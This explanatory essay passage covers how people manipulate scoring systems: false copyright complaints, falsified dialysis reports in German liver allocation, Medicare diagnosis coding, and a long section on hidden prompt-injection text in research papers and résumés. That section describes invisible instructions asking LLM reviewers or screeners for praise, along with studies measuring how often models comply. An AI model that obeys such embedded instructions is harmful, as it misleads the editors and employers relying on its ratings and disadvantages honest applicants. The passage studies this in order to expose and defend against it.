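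*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* comes closest to a study of wrongly accused users. It examined 135 videos in which YouTube creators discussed copyright enforcement, and found that the creators blamed other creators, YouTube and media conglomerates. Creators who make videos about a dispute are probably angrier than those who don't, and some of the copyright claims against them may have been valid. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* describes a woman in Berlin who gave up social media after repeated abuse, including false reports, and felt less able to take part in civic life.

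This is decent evidence that false complaints cause grievance, but it doesn't show how widespread or lasting that grievance is. A better test would be to survey people whose accounts a platform wrongly suspended and later restored, and compare their trust in the platform with that of similar users it never suspended. The attackers mostly wanted to silence people, gain customers or make money. Distrust of the platform was a by-product, and a platform that nobody trusted would have been less useful to them.

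### Removing quickly with fewer mistakes

Slow removal also harms people. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. According to the digital rights group SMEX, the Board found that Meta's failure to spot the threats quickly had exposed her to "intolerable risk for a period". Copyright owners have a weaker but still reasonable complaint. Dominic Young, who runs a payments company for publishers, told Waugh that owners must search the whole internet for stolen copies, while the uploader and the platform profit until a notice arrives.

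Speed matters most for individual posts, though. A platform could hide a disputed video immediately but have a person review the case before suspending the whole account, unless the account is being used to threaten somebody. In its decision, the Oversight Board also called for appeals that let users give written reasons, with priority for human review in difficult cases. With these safeguards, Nguyen Van Dai might have lost a few posts for a few days instead of his account for five months.

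Penalties for false complaints usually have little effect in practice. The DMCA lets victims and platforms claim damages for a knowing misrepresentation, but they have to find the sender and sue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher who has studied attacks on exiled journalists, told Waugh that she knew of no prosecution for a false notice in any of those cases. The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. This duty was among those that received the most negative opinions in the audits compared by the accounting firm KPMG. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, but banning one account does little to stop someone who has 65 accounts.

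Checking complainants' identities would make repeat offenders easier to recognise. This would suit copyright claims, since an honest owner has little reason to hide, but it could deter someone from reporting threats by a violent former partner. Restricting the most powerful tools to known companies also seems to work, judging by YouTube's figures, although these companies make mistakes too. One news channel registered public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own, and YouTube's automatic matching system then made claims against other channels, including NASA's.

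Counter-notices are a weak defence for the people most likely to need one. YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of those it received over removals in the second half of 2023. It requires the sender's address and passes a copy of an accepted counter-notice to the complainant, so a dissident in hiding would have to give their address to someone who might work for the government they fled. For Sánchez, the obstacle was the cost of appearing in a court in Arizona.

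Notifying the target immediately and publishing the notice is a cheaper safeguard, and it helps even when the complainant gives a false name. The Wall Street Journal used Lumen's archive to find patterns that no single victim could have seen, and Google restored 52,000 links after the newspaper shared its findings, according to Harvard Law School. Radsch told Waugh that Meta does not index its notices in the same way, so a researcher investigating a similar campaign on Instagram would have to rely on victims coming forward.

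## Falsified patient data and the German organ waiting list

In 2012 Germans learned that doctors had been reporting some patients as sicker than they were, which moved those patients up the ranking for donor livers. Like the officials in Zhengzhou and at the SSA, hospital staff had permission to enter the data. Others also have good reason to trust a hospital's description of its own patients, whereas a false complaint often comes from a stranger. The false entries were meant to help patients get transplants rather than to exclude anyone, but a liver can go to only one person, so a false entry could deprive someone else of a transplant.

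### How the MELD score ranks patients

Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands, distributes donor organs in eight European countries, including Germany. For each donated liver it draws up a match list of suitable patients. People in immediate danger of death and people who need several organs come first. The MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) determines the order of the rest. It estimates a patient's risk of dying within three months. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2017), that risk is 1 per cent at a score of 6 and 98 per cent at the maximum of 40.

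The score combines three blood values. Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails to clear it, creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail, and the INR rises as blood takes longer to clot. The formula in use at the time was

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of patients with failing kidneys, also changes their creatinine. Eurotransplant therefore ignored the measured value for anyone who had had dialysis at least twice in the previous week and used 4.0 instead, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains.

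Suppose a patient named Karl has a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2. The three terms come to 4.15, 4.54 and 1.74, and adding 6.43 gives a score of about 17. If his hospital falsely reports two dialysis sessions, the formula uses a creatinine of 4 instead, which raises that term to 13.27 and his score to about 28. The false report adds 9.57 × ln(4 ÷ creatinine) points, which is 11.5 for Karl but only 2.8 for someone whose creatinine is already 3.0, so it raises the score most when the patient's kidneys are fairly healthy.

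Even a score of 28 might not have got Karl a liver quickly. Germany had 1,815 people waiting for one, according to the Eurotransplant report for 2012 cited in *Strafbarkeit bei der Manipulation der Organallokation* (Rosenau, 2013). In September 2010, German patients who received a liver through the standard procedure had an average score of 34 (*Experience Since MELD Implementation*). The false reports helped patients most when they raised scores into the high thirties. The table shows six cases from the indictment of a surgeon in Göttingen, as reproduced in the regional court's judgment (Landgericht Göttingen, 2015). The scores and waiting-list places are the prosecutors' figures, not the court's findings.

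| Date of transplant | Correct score | Score with false dialysis report | Best place with correct score | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2010 | 36 | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| 16 July 2010 | 34 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 January 2011 | 34 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| 7 April 2011 | 34 | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| 11 May 2011 | 32 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 30 May 2011 | 26 | 36 | 34 | 2 |

The same rise from 34 to 40 moved one patient up one place and another up ten, because the effect depended on who else was waiting. In a seventh case, the prosecutors thought the false report had made no difference, since the patient would have been fifth without it.

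A high place on the waiting list brought an early offer but did not guarantee a transplant. The surgeon or the patient could refuse a liver, for instance because it was of poor quality and the patient could safely wait for another. Eurotransplant then offered it to the next person. After an average of 7.4 refusals, it switched to a faster procedure in which hospitals chose the recipient. About 35 per cent of livers allocated in Germany between October 2008 and October 2011 were allocated through this procedure, so a doctor did not always need a false score to favour a patient.

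### An anonymous call and the audits

On 4 July 2011 an anonymous caller asked the German organ donation foundation, the DSO, whether Göttingen's university hospital was involved in criminal dealings or whether people bought organs directly from the foundation. The call concerned the last transplant in the table, whose recipient had come from Russia. Investigators from the German Medical Association found that he had not had the dialysis his hospital had reported, and that the hospital had put him on the waiting list before he had gone six months without alcohol, the minimum the association's guidelines required for patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis. The affair became public in August 2012.

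Until then the association's auditors had examined individual cases only when they had reason for suspicion. From autumn 2012 they visited every transplant centre and compared a sample of reports to Eurotransplant with the original patient files. *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises the results for 2010 to 2012. The auditors checked 2,153 liver, heart and lung transplants in 61 programmes. They judged that there were systematic violations in 14 programmes, or 23 per cent, and in almost 19 per cent of the transplants. Five of the 14 were liver programmes, five heart and four lung. The newspaper taz reported in September 2013 that the university hospital in Münster was among the liver centres involved.

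The methods depended on the organ. Heart centres misreported the drugs their patients were receiving, because a high dose over a long period gave a patient priority. Lung patients could look sicker if staff tested blood from a vein, which contains less oxygen than blood from an artery. Some centres altered or blacked out original records, and one lung centre no longer had the originals for several patients. The auditors found no sign that hospitals had favoured privately insured patients.

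Verrel took part in many of these audits and chairs the commission that drafts the allocation guidelines, so he is well informed but not neutral. The 19 per cent includes breaches of the six-month alcohol rule as well as false data, and those breaches made up a considerable part of the complaints against liver centres. Verrel also acknowledges that the audit teams did not always apply the same standards.

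### The surgeon's trial

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in 11 cases, arguing that he had accepted the risk that patients he had pushed down the list would die. They also accused him of causing three deaths through unnecessary transplants. He spent 11 months in custody, but the court acquitted him of all charges in May 2015 and ordered the state to compensate him.

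Landgericht Göttingen acquitted the surgeon but found that all ten dialysis reports in the indictment were false. It found that he had instigated six of them by telling the hospital's transplant coordinators about dialysis that had not happened, or by having someone else tell them. He had also caused a seventh report, but the court found that he might have believed it was true. The judges could not establish that he knew of the other three.

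He denied having made or ordered any false report. Prosecutors had looked for payments from patients and found none. His contract did give him a financial reason to operate, since he earned a bonus based on the number of liver transplants on top of his €170,000 salary. For 2010 he received €60,000 for 61 transplants, or nearly €1,000 each. But five of the six reports attributed to him date from 2011, when he received another €60,000 without any specific agreement on variable pay. The judges concluded that he had acted to help patients in danger of dying soon. The bonus may still have influenced him, but there is little evidence that it was his main motive.

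The court gave two main reasons for acquitting him over those six reports. It held that the allocation rules protect fairness in general rather than the life of any particular patient, because nobody on a match list has a right to a specific liver. It also found no intent to kill. The surgeon said he had trusted that patients with high scores would get plenty of offers, and the frequent refusals made this believable. No one could show that a particular person had died because of a false report, although the surgeon knew that some 400 to 500 people on the liver list had died without a timely offer.

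The judges also heard that the score was a poor guide to urgency in individual cases. Creatinine depends on muscle mass, so women and bedridden patients tend to score too low. Differences between laboratories' INR measurements typically shifted a score by three to five points and could shift it by 12, slightly more than the false dialysis report adds for Karl. This variation is a good reason to standardise the tests, but it hardly excuses falsifying them, because it does not favour the patients of doctors who are willing to lie.

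In June 2017 the BGH upheld the acquittal, relying mainly on the lack of intent in the cases involving false dialysis reports. It left open whether the rules protect individual patients. It also held that, as an absolute ban, the alcohol rule had no medical basis, since some patients would die before the six months were up. Verrel finds the ruling far from convincing and fears it sent doctors the wrong signal.

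By then parliament had changed the law. Since 2013, doctors and their staff have faced up to two years in prison for intentionally recording or reporting false health data to favour a patient on the waiting list. The law did not apply to what had happened in Göttingen, and the BGH noted that the new offence would have made little sense if such acts already counted as attempted manslaughter. Hospitals also had to let a group of specialists from different fields decide on listings, and doctors could report irregularities to a new confidential office. Prosecutions remained rare. An investigation of a transplant doctor in Essen, partly under the new law, ended without a verdict.

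### Did the scandal reduce organ donation?

Germany had about 1,200 deceased organ donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013, a fall of 27 per cent. The scandal may not explain all of the fall, because sources disagree about when the decline began. Ritschl's *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* describes a stable rate of around 14 donors per million people from 2006 to 2011. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival and Waiting List* reports a steady fall from 15.5 per million in 2010 to 9.3 in 2017, which would put the start about two years before the public heard of Göttingen.

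The number of donors fell by 6.6 per cent, from 1,162 in the first 11 months of 2010 to 1,085 in the same months of 2011. If it had kept falling at that rate, there would have been about 946 donors in the same months of 2013. There were 802, which is 144 fewer. The earlier trend would then explain roughly half of the fall of 283 since 2011. If the number would otherwise have stayed level, as Ritschl's figures suggest, the trend explains none of the fall. This calculation is rough because it infers a trend from one year's change, and the scandal may not have caused the part of the fall that the trend leaves unexplained.

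Hospitals are another likely cause. In a 2018 analysis of German hospital records, Kevin Schulte and colleagues found that the number of patients who could have become donors rose by about 14 per cent between 2010 and 2015, but that hospitals contacted the DSO about fewer of them. Many possible donations therefore failed before anyone asked the family. The scandal may still have contributed, since doctors and nurses may have lost confidence in the system. But overworked staff who fail to identify donors would produce the same figures.

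Donation numbers were lowest in 2017, five years after the scandal broke, and then rose by a fifth in a single year. This pattern does not fit a simple loss of trust followed by a gradual recovery. A better test would compare how often families refused consent just before and just after August 2012. Distrust should make families more likely to refuse when asked, whereas poor reporting by hospitals should reduce the number of families asked.

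The scandal probably reduced donations, and even a modest effect would have been serious. If it caused only a quarter of the 144 missing donations, and each donor would have given three organs, patients lost about 108 organs in 11 months. The indictment, by comparison, concerned 11 livers that the surgeon had allegedly obtained for his own patients by breaking the rules. This resembles the RAND scenario, in which distrust spreads much further than the tampering, although nobody in Göttingen seems to have wanted to spread distrust.

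Donation has since partly recovered. DSO's *Organspende und Transplantation in Deutschland* (2026) gives the official count as 965 donors in 2023, 953 in 2024 and 985 in 2025, the highest since 2012 but still 18 per cent below 2011. Kemper (2026), in *Mehr Menschen spenden Organe für Transplantation*, reported another slight rise in the first five months of 2026. At the end of 2025, 8,199 people were waiting for an organ, and lack of consent was the most common reason a possible donation failed, according to DocCheck's *Organspende in Deutschland*.

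### Why people game a score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person based on their features x. The Contestant sees the rule and may change x to other features y at a cost c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes features only if c(x, y) is less than 2 for some accepted y. The Jury wants its decisions to match what the person deserved on the original features.

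In one example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it wants pupils whose parents own at least 100 books. A place is worth €500 to the parents and a book costs €10, so parents will buy up to 49 books to get their child in. If the school sets the cut-off at 100, it admits everyone whose parents started with 51 or more. If it anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 149, parents who started with 100 buy the other 49, while those who started with 99 don't, because they would have to spend the full €500. The school now admits the pupils it wanted, but some of their parents have spent money on books that nobody reads.

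Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. When costs are more complicated, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard to find even a rule that no small change would improve.

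Raising the cut-off would not have worked for livers. If Eurotransplant had given fewer points for every dialysis report to allow for false ones, patients who really were on dialysis at honest hospitals would have dropped down the list. A false report also takes a doctor almost no money or effort, unlike acquiring 49 books. The false reports were data poisoning, since a false record determined the score. They were not gaming in Hardt and colleagues' sense, which covers only behaviour within the rules. One heart centre came closer to gaming by giving its patients drugs at intervals that exactly matched the deadlines for renewing their priority status. The centre defended this as modern treatment, which Verrel found far-fetched.

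Both practices make the score less accurate. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 28. If all the scores are correct, 30 per cent of the patients will die within three months. If 25 of them should have a score of 17, where the risk is 10 per cent, the death rate in the group falls to 25 per cent. Statisticians who later used these records to update the formula would underestimate the risk to patients whose true score is 28. Hardt and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

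Audits make false reports riskier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that research on how people game decision systems has neglected the risk of an audit. If auditors check one transplant in five and always recognise a false report, a penalty deters a doctor only if it is more than five times as large as the benefit of lying. Perhaps no penalty would deter a doctor who believes that a patient will otherwise die. Still, the German audits seem to have helped, since auditors found far fewer violations in later rounds and no systematic ones among transplants from 2016 to 2018. Some doctors may have become better at hiding false data, but auditors can compare a report with laboratory and dialysis records that several people would have to falsify.

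### Paying insurers for sicker patients

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, creates the same incentive, though only money is at stake. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member, based partly on a risk score. The score depends in part on the member's recorded diagnoses, so that insurers have no reason to avoid sick people. Suppose an average member brings in $1,000 a month, and a diagnosis of diabetes with complications adds 0.3 to a score of 1.0. Recording the diagnosis would earn the insurer another $3,600 a year, whether or not the patient receives more treatment.

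Insurers search old medical records and send nurses to members' homes to look for further diagnoses. Many of these diagnoses are correct, so recording them is gaming rather than fraud, but the government has also accused insurers of reporting illnesses that patients did not have. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every condition because they are mostly paid for the services they provide. The same person can therefore look sicker after joining a private plan.

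The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that this more intensive coding would raise payments to the plans by about $40 billion that year, even after the government's 5.9 per cent cut to all the plans' risk scores. The cut has the same drawback as the school's higher cut-off, because an insurer that records diagnoses no more intensively than traditional Medicare loses 5.9 per cent, while an aggressive one still comes out ahead. Between 2024 and 2026 the government phased in a new formula that no longer pays for many of the diagnoses that plans had reported unusually often.

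Insurers reply that MedPAC compares groups of people who differ in ways its method does not capture. They also argue that traditional Medicare records too few illnesses, and that home visits find conditions early enough to treat. Home visits may well do this for some patients, but that does not settle whether the extra payments are justified. Payment rates are based on what patients with each diagnosis cost in traditional Medicare, where doctors tend to record a condition when they are treating it. If a private plan adds milder cases that need little care, its payments can be too high even when the diagnoses are accurate.

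## Hidden instructions in papers and job applications read by language models

The transplant doctors and the insurers changed the facts that went into a formula. People judged by a large language model (LLM) can also try to change its instructions, by writing new ones into the documents they submit. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden requests for praise in their papers, in case a reviewer asked a chatbot to assess the papers. Job applicants had already tried similar tricks on recruitment software.

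### How a document can carry instructions

Suppose a firm uses an LLM to rate accountants' applications from 1 to 10. Its software extracts the text of each résumé and adds it to the firm's instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, explain that the model then receives one prompt containing both the task and the data. It processes the prompt as a single sequence of words and word fragments. A well-written database program can store any text typed into a name field without running it as a command, but an LLM has no equally reliable way to keep data separate from instructions. Developers train models to put the user's instructions ahead of any in a document, but this training sometimes fails. If a résumé contains an instruction to give the top mark, the model may follow it as though the firm had written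 it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

A recruiter who saw such a sentence would probably reject the applicant, so applicants hide it. White text on a white page is invisible to a person, but software can still extract it.

Older adversarial inputs work differently. A simple image classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount, nobody will notice the difference, but the total will rise by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That is enough to change the decision on a picture that was 0.5 short of the threshold. Tiny changes can also add up in real classifiers, which are more complicated.

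To alter an image so that a system misclassifies it, an attacker needs to know the model's weights or approximate them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) uses a common method of sending many images to the system, training a copy on its answers and looking for changes that work on the copy. No pixel may change by more than a small set limit, and the changes look like noise to a person. A hidden instruction requires no copy or calculation, and the same plain sentence may work on several models. It is also easier to detect, because anyone who extracts the text can read it.

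### Requests for praise in research papers

Nikkei found the hidden text in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work that has often not yet been peer reviewed. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to the copy of Nikkei's article in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5475*. The 17 papers were mostly in computer science, and many authors seem to have copied the wording from one another (Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 papers, with prompts ranging from a bare request for a good review to a detailed framework for the evaluation.

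In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced the idea of hiding instructions in papers to a Twitter post of November 2024 and a paper submitted the following month, both of which described the weakness in order to expose it. Hidden text aimed at LLMs goes back further. According to Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl used it in early 2023 to get Microsoft's Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel.

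One author told Nikkei he would withdraw his paper. Another defended the hidden text as protection against "lazy reviewers" who used AI when they should not. His complaint was legitimate, since many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to upload confidential manuscripts to a chatbot, but some reviewers use AI anyway. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews for one 2024 conference were AI-assisted. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) calls the hidden text a sting operation that affects only reviewers who are breaking the rules. Gelman told the Washington Post that he found the authors' response understandable (*Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*).

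Lin rejects the defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. This seems right, since a trap needs only an odd phrase that would show up in a chatbot's review. An author who asks for praise benefits whenever a reviewer's chatbot complies, and then has little reason to report the reviewer.

Hidden instructions to AI reviewers have since appeared in a published journal article. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reported that *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* printed them in October 2026. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article the next month for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case, in which the researcher Nick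 Brown found tiny text, coloured to match its surroundings, in a preprint's graph. The journal version did not contain the text.

*Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), an automated digest from Tomorrow's Publisher that draws on Retraction Watch, reports that the researchers who wrote the retracted article admitted adding the text to a revised manuscript. It is unknown whether any reviewer gave the manuscript to an LLM, but the editors and typesetters evidently missed the hidden text. A simple comparison of the printed page with the extracted text would have revealed it.

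### Traps set by conference organisers

In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in submitted papers to detect reviewers who broke a ban on using LLMs. They had assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, one forbidding LLMs and the other allowing limited help. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and added an invisible instruction telling any LLM to use both in its review. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged case.

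The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML also rejected 497 papers because the author who had to review in return for submitting had broken the rule, which penalised co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. The number of violations was probably higher, since the method was public for almost the whole review period and mainly caught people who pasted in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

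This is the best available evidence that hidden text can change real reviews, because the planted phrases appeared in them. But the organisers asked for something harmless, and a model that inserts an odd phrase on request might still refuse to praise a bad paper. It is unknown whether an author's hidden text ever got a paper accepted.

*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports objections to a similar trap that NeurIPS used in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text in a paper, assumed that its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection when he saw hidden text in a second paper. He argued that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming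 support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews. Auer's mistake shows that a trap can harm honest authors if reviewers don't know who set it, though neither man's impression is a measurement of trust.

### How far hidden text moves a review

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had various LLMs write 1,000 reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100 per cent, but many of the models recommended accepting over 95 per cent of papers without any manipulation. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested wording from real preprints on GPT-4o. The hidden text had no clear effect, and the model went on listing weaknesses. However, weak papers have the most to gain from such text, and GPT-4o had already given the two test papers average ratings of 8.3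 and 8.

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested how hidden text affects AI reviews, using four versions of a urology paper, three of which contained deliberate flaws. Three small models never recommended acceptance without hidden text and almost always did with it. Hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that identified all the flaws from 18.9 to 8.5 per cent. Instructing the models to be strict did not stop the scores from rising. The effects are large, but the study used versions of a single paper and models that were already old when the results appeared.

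A larger medical experiment is harder to interpret. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each give recommendations on 180 manuscripts, then hid text in the manuscripts asking for the opposite recommendation. The hidden text changed the recommendation in 608 of 720 cases (84 per cent). When they warned the models to ignore any recommendation inside the manuscript, 77 per cent still changed. DeepSeek detected the hidden text in 61 per cent of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in over 99 per cent.

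The researchers concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help, but 643 of the 720 tests tried to turn an acceptance into a rejection, because the models had accepted most manuscripts at first. Somebody might do this to a rival's manuscript, but authors want to turn rejections into acceptances. Among the 77 initial rejections, hidden text produced 58 acceptances (75 per cent) without a warning and 31 (40 per cent) with one, so the warning seems to have helped considerably against self-promotion. Some of these changes may be chance, because nobody reran the unaltered manuscripts to see how often the models' decisions would have changed anyway.

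Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They measured how often a hidden instruction raised the rating of papers that a model had first rated below 8 out of 10. The table gives some of their results for ICLR 2025.

| Model and release date | Papers first rated below 8 | Of these, rating rose | Of these, rating reached 8 or more |
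|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 13.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% |

The newest model in the table was among the easiest to manipulate, so resistance depends on how a developer trains a model and not just on its age. The comparison is uneven, though. Gemini rated so few papers below 8 that its figures rest on only about 40. GPT-5.4 almost never gave an 8, which makes the last column a harder test for it, so its low figure for any rise in score is better evidence of resistance. More capable models have appeared since these tests, and they could be more or less resistant.

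A journal can block many hidden instructions by comparing the visible page with the extracted text and deleting whatever a person could not see. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that prompting the model to look for hidden instructions catches many of them but works less well once attackers adapt. Deleting hidden text does not, however, protect against persuasive visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded only the abstracts of papers, without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded in about 38 per cent of attempts and raised scores by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. Rewording took five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. An editor could hardly forbid authors to improve an abstract, so this is closer to gaming than to forgery.

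Banning LLMs from reviewing would avoid the problem, but the drawbacks of a ban are growing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. They also note that the AAAI-26 conference gave 22,977 papers a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Where the AI review is official, an author can no longer defend hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using an LLM.

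### Job applications

Zhang and colleagues made the best count of hidden text in real applications, examining 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1 per cent contained hidden text that they judged manipulative. The share rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing along with the number of applications.

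One of the researchers works at hireEZ, which now uses their detection methods in its products, so the company benefits if employers worry about hidden text. But academics at several universities also took part, and a figure of 1 per cent is hardly alarming. The researchers checked a small sample of flagged cases by hand and found that most did contain hidden text, but this check is less informative about how many cases they missed.

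The 1 per cent also covers much more than instructions to LLMs, since over 90 per cent of the hidden text consisted of material such as lists of skills or invented experience. If the remaining tenth is spread evenly, only about 200 of the résumés, or one in 1,000, contained instructions to a model. Some of the résumés were several years old, and hidden keywords can also fool older software that counts words. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that invented qualifications may work better than instructions, because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and past jobs before scoring it. An interview or a call to a former employer might expose these inventions, as with any other lie on a résumé.

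In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally experienced and one added a direct instruction, that applicant rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. A boast alone worked just as well with DeepSeek but raised the applicant by only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini.

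In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. With DeepSeek, a direct instruction raised a less experienced applicant by an average of 6.5 places. If the model would otherwise have ranked the five more experienced applicants first, a less experienced applicant would have moved, on average, from eighth place to between first and second. This suggests that less experienced applicants routinely overtook more experienced ones with this model and instruction, although Baxi and colleagues describe such results as occasional. An employer who followed such a ranking would interview the wrong person. The experiment covered only one job, measured quality only by years of experience and did not have a human recruiter review the ranking.

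When an applicant gains an interview by using hidden text, honest applicants have less chance of getting one. Suppose a firm interviews three of ten equally good applicants, so each has a 30 per cent chance. If one secures an interview with hidden text, the other nine compete for two places and their chance falls to 22 per cent. In the experiment, the advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick and nearly vanished when about 80 per cent did. Employers could not rely on this, because hidden text is rare in the real data, and it works best when few applicants use it.

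Employers who automatically reject any résumé with hidden text would also harm honest applicants, since faulty file conversion can leave invisible text by accident. It would be fairer to remove the hidden text, score the rest of the résumé and ask the applicant about what was removed. Courts may need a similar policy. Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection* describes a litigant without a lawyer who hid instructions in US court filings in 2026 and hid more after being caught.

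### May people alter their own inputs?

Some researchers defend people who alter what they submit to a system that serves them badly. Bhange and colleagues imagine a photo-sharing site whose software mislabels certain users' pictures, so fewer people find those pictures. If the company won't fix the problem, the users can pool their access to the site and work out a slight alteration for each type of picture. In tests on standard image collections, not a real platform, this closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served groups and left other groups' results almost unchanged. With as few as five to ten people, pooling could cost less than acting alone.

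Earlier work on algorithmic collective action examines how an organised group can steer a system by changing its own data or behaviour. In the #DeclineNow campaign, for example, drivers for the delivery company DoorDash refused low-paying orders so that its software would raise the pay. The drivers did not deceive the software, because they really were unwilling to work for the amount offered.

The photographers have a strong case because they alter their pictures so that the software correctly labels a dog as a dog. A hidden request for praise is meant to get a favourable answer whether or not the work deserves it. Correct labels also do little harm to other users, whereas an interview given to one applicant is unavailable to another. However, the same technique could be used to push a picture towards a false label.

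An applicant might still have a claim like the photographers'. If screening software ignores a foreign accounting qualification, an applicant who adds the local equivalent in hidden text makes the decision more accurate. But visible text would give the software the same information and let a recruiter check it. Hiding the text is defensible only if an honest, visible correction would fail, and applicants who never learn how the software works can seldom know that. Employers could remove much of the excuse for hiding text by explaining what their software looks for and letting rejected applicants ask a person to read their file.

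Authors who suspect a reviewer of using a chatbot are in a similar position, since they can complain to an editor but usually lack proof. A neutral trap could provide that proof, but Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct. Organisers may therefore set traps that authors may not. This difference is reasonable as long as organisers apply the same test to every paper and gain nothing from a good or bad review, but it means authors must rely on organisers to look for violations.

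## Fake taxi orders in Moscow and false traffic signals

A false taxi order sends a real car onto the road, unlike hidden text in a résumé, which affects the decision on one application. On the morning of 1 September 2022, somebody placed bulk orders with Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest taxi-hailing service, sending dozens of drivers to the same part of Moscow. The taxis jammed part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main avenue into the city centre.

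### How long the jam lasted, and who caused it

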